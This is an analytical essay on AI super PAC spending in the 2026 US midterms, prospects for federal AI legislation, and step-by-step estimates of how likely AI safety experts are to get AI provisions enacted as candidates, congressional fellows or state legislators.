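Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry's PACs failed while safety PACs "won big". He calls South Carolina the only competitive race that Leading the Future entered, though Sataua also lists the network in Montana and Florida. His broader judgment that AI decided few votes outside local contests and ballot measures is easier to defend, but it weakens the case that voters rewarded the safety groups.

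Win rates are a poor measure of these groups. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. A group that backs 20 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning can expect 19 victories even if its spending has no effect. It may still gain goodwill from the winners, which is probably one reason to spend on safe seats.

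The advertisements seldom gave voters a choice about AI either. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One of the ads, paid for by Leading the Future's Democratic arm, praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA", President Trump's movement. Another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". When a candidate wins after an ad like that, it is hard to claim a mandate for any AI policy.

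The super PACs' more important aim may have been to frighten other politicians. An analyst quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) doubted that one junior member would have much effect on AI regulation, and thought the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to candidates considering stricter rules. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, said much the same to Rogelberg.

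The visible evidence suggests this did not work very well. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) describes the groups changing tactics after a backlash from both parties, and Stan reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But election results would not show whether a legislator had quietly decided against sponsoring an AI bill. Counting strict AI bills by state, before and after the attacks on Bores, would be a better test.

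### The outlook for the new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, McQue (2026) expects stiff opposition from the Trump administration. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, an essay published on 1 December, Trahan (2026) argued that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver.

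Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of the year. He thinks it will require testing and approval of the most powerful models and override fewer state laws. His guess about what Democrats want is reasonable, but his timetable looks optimistic given how long technical bills usually take. Democrats also disagree among themselves. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a rush of rival proposals in the weeks before the election, along with fears that Republicans would push through their own bill before losing control.

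If Democrats held the 56 Senate seats that Hashim estimates, they would need four Republicans to end debate on a bill. Trump could then veto it. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes. Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans to reach those totals, even if they held 261 House seats, Hashim's upper limit. Hashim thinks the scale of the defeat could persuade Trump to sign a bill he would have rejected a year earlier. Wiener calls himself only "cautiously optimistic", and Newsroom America reports that Trump has called concerns about catastrophic AI risk a "hoax".

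When control changes, Republicans will also lose their committee chairs and most of their say over which bills advance, so Obernolte's knowledge of AI will have less influence on legislation unless Democrats want a bipartisan bill. Trahan, who has no technical degree, will have a better chance to set a bill's terms.

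## Estimating the chances for someone with AI safety expertise

A first-time candidate for Congress with AI safety expertise has perhaps a 0.6% chance of getting an AI provision into federal law within about six years. An applicant for a congressional fellowship has about the same chance at a much lower cost. A state legislator who already holds a seat has perhaps a 14% chance of getting one into state law. Most of the steps behind these estimates are guesses, so this section sets them out one at a time to let readers change any they disagree with.

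### The odds that career advisers have published

The best-known estimates come from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do as much good as they can. *What are your chances of getting elected to Congress, if you try?* (2015) starts with the 102 members who had once been congressional staff. It estimates that there are about 100,000 current and former staffers aged 40 to 75, so roughly 1 in 1,000 of them held a seat. Members serve about 12 years on average, so the seats turn over about three times in those 35 years, which raises a staffer's lifetime odds to about 1 in 330. 80,000 Hours guessed that only one in eight staffers wants to run, which gives those who do odds of about 1 in 40.

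The estimate depends heavily on that guess. If only one in sixteen staffers wanted a seat, those who did would have about a 1 in 20 chance of getting one. The pool of 100,000 also assumes that staff stay for five years, but Kao and Ji found that people in House members' offices stayed just over two. Stays that short would make the pool about two and a half times larger and, under the original guess, cut the ambitious staffer's odds to around 1 in 100.

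80,000 Hours used the same method to estimate that between 1 in 8 and 1 in 12 Harvard law graduates who seriously consider running will reach Congress. Contacts at the school supplied the number who consider it. Both estimates are lifetime odds for groups that do unusually well in politics, so they can't be compared directly with the 7% of technical newcomers who won in 2018, which is a rate per campaign.

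The British figures are higher but are based on fewer people. 80,000 Hours' *How hard is it to become Prime Minister of the United Kingdom?* traced 22 former presidents of Oxford's student union and its debating society, mostly from the 1970s and 1980s. Ten had gone into politics, and four of those had become MPs. Assuming that half of the four people it couldn't trace had also tried and failed, 4 out of 12 became MPs, which is the published 1 in 3. A 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 12 runs from about 14% to 61%. The 1 in 300 chance of becoming prime minister is extrapolated from that 1 in 3.

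80,000 Hours' *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician* also puts a monetary value on the influence that a graduate of Oxford's politics, philosophy and economics course who wants a political career can expect to have. It gives this person 1/300 of the influence that MPs and ministers have, and gives MPs and ministers 1/16 of the influence over a £720 billion budget, which comes to £150 million. It then divides this by between 2 and 20, because politicians with unusual or very specific goals have trouble finding allies, which gives £7.5 million to £75 million. The budget is a known figure and the share of MPs who took the course is roughly known, but the 1/16 and the final discount are judgement calls. 80,000 Hours says the error is at least tenfold.

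80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing* reports that individual staffers on the appropriations committees have on several occasions changed an agency's budget by around $100 million. This claim came from conversations with government employees, and the whole profile drew on interviews with only four people. It acknowledges that there is little evidence on what staff contribute. People tend to remember changes that large and forget the years when nothing changed, and the figure doesn't subtract what another staffer in the same job would have done. Budget changes are also a poor measure of influence on AI safety, where the aim is usually to get a rule adopted.

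None of these estimates covers technical experts or tracks whether people who enter a legislature go on to change a law. The ladder of influence can track this if each rung has its own probability, conditional on reaching the one below. The next three estimates each allow the person up to four years inside a legislature.

### A first-time candidate for Congress

This estimate is for someone with AI safety expertise who has never held office and has just declared for a House seat. The high case uses the 7% rate for all technical newcomers in 2018, and the middle case uses the rate of roughly 4% for those who had never held office.

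| Rung | Chance, given the rung below (low / middle / high) | Chance from the start | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wins a seat | 2 / 4 / 7% | 2 / 4 / 7% | Measured in 2018, then adjusted |
| 2. Leaders or colleagues ask for advice on AI | 50 / 80 / 95% | 1 / 3.2 / 6.7% | Judgement |
| 3. Changes the text of an AI bill | 50 / 75 / 90% | 0.5 / 2.4 / 6% | Judgement |
| 4. Gets the provision enacted | 10 / 25 / 50% | 0.05 / 0.6 / 3% | Judgement, checked against data |
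| 5. Major law that would otherwise have failed | 0.5 / 2 / 10% | Under 0.001 / 0.012 / 0.3% | Judgement |

In the middle case, 15% of those who win a seat get an AI provision enacted (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.25). A rough check gives about the same figure. House members average about 0.4 sponsored laws per Congress, or perhaps 0.8 counting text that passes inside other bills, which makes 1.6 over four years. If a newcomer manages half as many and a fifth of those concern AI, the expected number is 0.16, which implies about a 15% chance of at least one.

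We have almost no data on the last rung. None of the five best-known scientist-legislators clearly reached it. Zero out of five is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 45%, but those five were famous for their achievements, so the rate for ordinary members should be much lower.

Some supporters of AI safety candidates have been far more optimistic. After Carrick Flynn lost his 2022 primary in Oregon, *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* estimated that over 30% of American effective altruists would have a better than 20% chance of reaching Congress if they devoted themselves to their local community and practised speaking to voters. Its main argument was that Flynn came second out of nine despite weak local ties and little training. But he lost by a wide margin, about 19% to 38% according to *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon*. A 20% chance is also slightly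 higher than the 17% estimated earlier for technical candidates who had already held office and ran in a landslide year. It may be right for someone who first spends several years as a city councillor, but it is much too high for a newcomer.

Winning would also bring a lot of unrelated work. *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* points out that members vote on every bill, not just the few they ran to influence, and that most of the opposition they face has nothing to do with their cause. This is one reason the table doesn't assume that an AI specialist in the House would spend most of their time on AI.

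A candidate who starts campaigning in early 2027 and wins would take office in January 2029 and complete four years in January 2033. 80,000 Hours' *US electoral politics*, which generally encourages running, warns that a race takes months or years of full-time work, often unpaid, and can easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### An applicant for a congressional fellowship

TechCongress's early classes probably admitted fewer than one in ten applicants, so the middle case uses 8%. Someone with strong AI credentials who applies to several programmes could have better odds. But Khan lists TechCongress's current focus areas as climate and energy, government innovation, and research policy, so AI experience may not stand out there as much as it once did.

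| Rung | Chance, given the rung below (low / middle / high) | Chance from the start | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wins a place in Congress | 3 / 8 / 20% | 3 / 8 / 20% | Rough data |
| 2. The office asks for advice on AI | 60 / 80 / 95% | 1.8 / 6.4 / 19% | Judgement |
| 3. Changes the text of an AI bill | 20 / 40 / 65% | 0.36 / 2.6 / 12% | Judgement, plus measured retention |
| 4. Sees the provision enacted | 10 / 25 / 45% | 0.04 / 0.64 / 5.6% | Judgement |
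| 5. Major law that would otherwise have failed | 0.1 / 0.5 / 2% | Under 0.001 / 0.003 / 0.11% | Judgement |

The chances of changing a bill's text (the third step) and of that change becoming law (the fourth) depend on how long the fellow stays. About 27% of TechCongress fellows became congressional staff. If a fellow who leaves after a year has a 30% chance of changing a bill's text, and one who stays for four years has a 70% chance, the average is 0.73 × 0.3 + 0.27 × 0.7, or 41%. If 15% of the leavers' changes and 35% of the stayers' become law, the average across all changes is 24%. The table rounds these to 40% and 25%.

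On those assumptions, the 27% who stay account for two-thirds of the enacted provisions. For an applicant who already knows they will go back to industry after a year, the chance from the start is therefore about 0.3% instead of 0.64%.

The middle estimates for the candidate and the applicant are too close to rank, but applying requires much less sacrifice. An application takes a few weekends and can be repeated the next year, while a losing candidate may have given up a salary for a year or more. TechCongress's latest deadline was in late June, and fellows start in January. On the same schedule, someone who applies in 2027 would start in 2028 and finish four years on the Hill about five years from now.

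### A state legislator or staffer

The third person is already in a state legislature, which makes the comparison unfair unless it also counts the chance of getting there.

| Rung | Chance, given the rung below (low / middle / high) | Chance from the start | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Holds a seat | 100% | 100% | Given |
| 2. Leaders or colleagues ask for advice on AI | 60 / 80 / 95% | 60 / 80 / 95% | Judgement |
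| 3. Changes the text of an AI bill | 50 / 70 / 90% | 30 / 56 / 86% | Judgement |
| 4. Gets the provision enacted | 10 / 25 / 50% | 3 / 14 / 43% | Judgement, with a few cases |
| 5. Major law that would otherwise have failed | 1 / 5 / 15% | 0.03 / 0.7 / 6.4% | Judgement |

Scott Wiener and Alex Bores both got frontier AI laws enacted, while Doug Fiefia's bill failed in Utah and Jerry McNerney's stalled in California. That is a 50% success rate, but these cases are well known because the bills went far enough to attract attention, so 50% belongs in the high case. The low case applies to a member of the minority party, or of a legislature that meets for a few weeks a year and has few staff.

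For someone who still has to win a seat, the estimate must include the chance of winning. 314 Action says about a third of the candidates it has backed at all levels won, but it chooses whom to back, so the middle case should be lower. If the chance of winning is 10%, 20% or 35%, the chance of an enacted provision falls to 0.3%, 2.8% or 15%, and the route takes about six years instead of four. 80,000 Hours argues that state races are neglected, noting that six California assembly candidates had no primary opponent in 2024. That is encouraging for someone in the right district, though some of those candidates probably had no opponent because nobody thought they could be beaten.

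A staffer who handles AI for such a legislator might deserve credit for the change in half the cases where it becomes law. In the middle case, the staffer's overall chance of getting a change into law and deserving credit for it is then 7%, and the staffer doesn't have to win an election first.

Even for a newcomer, the estimated chances are four or five times better by the state route than by the federal ones. A state provision may be worth less than a federal one, since it usually covers fewer people and Congress can override it. California's legislature is an exception because the largest AI developers can't easily avoid the state's rules.

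The low and high columns exaggerate the uncertainty somewhat, because the low column multiplies several pessimistic guesses and the high column several optimistic ones. If the guesses are independent, they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. But they may well be correlated, since a person who is good at winning votes from the public is probably also better than average at winning them from colleagues.

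### What present conditions change

The estimates so far apply to a fairly ordinary period, which the next few years won't be for AI policy. The next table accounts for five current conditions by applying multipliers, all of them judgements, to the middle estimate of the chance that a provision is enacted.

| | Candidate for Congress | Fellowship applicant | State legislator in office |
|---|---|---|---|
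| Years from start to finish | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Middle estimate | 0.6% | 0.64% | 14% |
| High public interest in AI | × 1.3 | × 1.3 | × 1.3 |
| Few technical colleagues | × 1.1 | × 1.1 | × 1.1 |
| Organised money on both sides | × 1 (0.5 to 2) | × 1 | × 1 (0.7 to 1.3) |
| New majority in Congress | × 1 | × 1 | × 0.8 |
| Short AI timelines | × 0.52 | × 0.61 | × 0.72 |
| Adjusted estimate | 0.45% | 0.56% | 12% |

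Public interest helps because legislators pass more bills on subjects voters care about. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. But the poll question combined AI with data centres, which people oppose for reasons such as electricity bills. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) adds that more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war than AI and data centres. A provision on testing frontier models therefore gets only some of the benefit of this public interest.

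The shortage of technical people mostly affects the second rung, being asked for advice. 80,000 Hours emphasizes this shortage and suggests that an expert would probably be the only person in a given legislature with that depth of knowledge. The chance of being asked is already 80% in the tables, so it can't rise much, and being the only expert doesn't help someone win a majority.

Money could greatly help or hurt a candidate, so the multiplier is 1 with a wide range around it. Gage reports that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million, including $27.9 million from the side that wants light regulation, while Sataua puts the total at $79 million. That side lost its competitive general-election races but had more than $20 million left, and says it is looking to 2028, the first year a new candidate could run for a full term. Someone known for AI safety could attract both attacks and support,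 as Bores did. Fellows don't face voters, so the effect on them should be small, apart from offices becoming warier about who pays the fellows.

The new Democratic majority is good for AI legislation but comes too early for most newcomers. Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong bill in the first months of 2027. Even if that takes until the end of the year, it will happen before the fellow arrives in 2028 or the candidate in 2029. They would work on amendments and oversight, which may matter just as much but isn't clearly easier. For state legislators, a federal law is as likely to remove their powers as to help them, which is the reason for the 0.8.

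Short timelines reduce the chances most. Suppose that each year there is a 15% chance that the most important decisions about advanced AI are made. The candidate waits two years for a seat, and their provision passes on average two years after that, so the chance that it comes in time is 0.85⁴, or 52%. The fellow needs about three years and the state legislator two. At 30% a year, the chances would be 24% for the candidate, 34% for the fellow and 49% for the state legislator. 80,000 Hours argues that electoral work suits people who expect advanced AI soon, because elections give results within a year or two. That is true of working on someone else's campaign but less true of running for office, since 80,000 Hours says in the same profile that junior legislators take years to build influence.

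### Averages and exceptional people

A common objection to this kind of estimate is that a handful of members and staff do most of the important work, so the average describes almost nobody. 80,000 Hours accepts a similar point about elections, and suspects that a small number of law graduates have a very high chance of reaching Congress while most have almost none.

The objection is right about the distribution, but it helps an individual only if they can tell which group they belong to. In an invented example, 10 of 100 fellows have a 62% chance of getting a provision enacted and the other 90 have a 2% chance. The average is 8%. No fellow's actual chance is 8%, but someone who doesn't know which group they are in should still use that figure.

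Forecasts made during Flynn's campaign show how hard it is to judge a candidate's chances. A prediction market gave him and Andrea Salinas about 50% each, which some supporters took to mean that the race was close, but *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* notes that it could equally mean that nobody knew who would win. Some evidence did point to Salinas, who won. A local Democratic organiser who replied to that essay counted fewer than ten donations to Flynn from Oregonians outside his family, and more than 750 to Salinas.

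A test can be wrong about most of the people it selects and still be very useful to someone deciding whether to spend six years on a campaign, so the usual reply that nobody can identify exceptional people beforehand goes a little too far. Suppose a simple test picks 80% of the strong fellows in the example and 20% of the rest. It would select 26 people, most of them wrongly, but their average chance would be about 20%, compared with under 4% for those it turned down.

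### Whether someone else would have done it

The fifth rung already accounts for what would have happened anyway, but the fourth doesn't, so the estimated chance of an enacted provision should be lowered further.

Fellows are the most obviously replaceable, since a programme that hadn't chosen one applicant would have taken the next on its list, who may know nearly as much about AI. Candidates can be replaceable too. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, shared his AI agenda. But 80,000 Hours argues that a different Democrat in Wiener's state Senate seat would probably have worked on other issues, and that a typical Republican wouldn't have led the House task force as Jay Obernolte did. That seems right about Wiener, who took up AI before other legislators did. Obernolte's presence affected who led the task force, but not necessarily the result, since its report had no legal force.

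A reasonable guess is that 30% of the provisions a legislator gets enacted would not have passed without that legislator, with a range of 10% to 60%. For a fellow, 20% seems more likely, with a range of 5% to 50%. Applying these percentages to the adjusted estimates gives about 1 in 750 for the candidate, 1 in 900 for the fellowship applicant and 1 in 30 for the sitting state legislator.

High public interest makes it more likely that someone else would do the expert's work, which offsets some of the benefit of that interest. When few politicians cared about AI safety, an advocate had trouble finding allies, and the discount for unusual goals in 80,000 Hours's British estimate would have been near its maximum. Now there are many more allies, and some of them would introduce the same bill themselves. An expert may therefore have more influence on details that other sponsors would get wrong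 than on whether a bill exists.

How easily someone can be replaced in the job they leave also matters. A safety researcher gives up little by trying politics if their laboratory can easily hire someone equally good, but one of the few people who can do a particular kind of research may be giving up more than a 1 in 900 chance is worth.

### Cheap signs of fit

Would-be candidates can learn a lot about their chances before they quit their jobs. Local donations are probably the best early sign. *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* cites work by the political scientist Adam Bonica, who found that early fundraising strongly predicted success in primaries. That may be partly because good candidates attract donors, but early donations are a useful sign either way. If someone asks a hundred people in the district for a small pledge and only five agree, local support is probably weak, and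 national donors can't make up for that. The organiser in Oregon put the cost of Flynn's campaign at $1,200 per vote.

Opponents also look at a candidate's past. Flynn had voted in only 2 of the previous 30 elections, partly because he had lived abroad, and this became one of the main attacks on him. Anyone considering a run can check their own voting record in a few minutes.

Volunteering on a campaign tests whether a person can stand the work. 80,000 Hours says it can take only a few weeks to start, and that candidates need to like people enough to talk to them all day. It also warns that people usually get only a few chances to run before others see them as unviable, so a race for Congress is a bad way to test whether the work suits them.

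A useful exercise for people considering staff jobs or fellowships is to write a two-page memo on a live AI bill and give it to someone who works in a legislature. If that reader can't say what the legislator should do next, adding technical detail won't improve the memo. TechCongress also asks applicants for a policy memo. 80,000 Hours says that people who dislike the idea of improving their networking are probably unsuited to congressional work.

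An internship is a longer test, but the result depends partly on money and connections. *How I got an entry level role in Congress* credits a committee internship, a university with many alumni on the Hill, and parents who paid the bills during unpaid work and a long job search. Someone without those advantages who doesn't get hired shouldn't conclude that they lack the ability.

Some tests also leave a public record. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* discusses the worry that donating to one party's candidates could make it harder to work for the other party's administration, and campaign work carries a similar risk. People who haven't chosen a party yet can start with the memo, which they can keep private.
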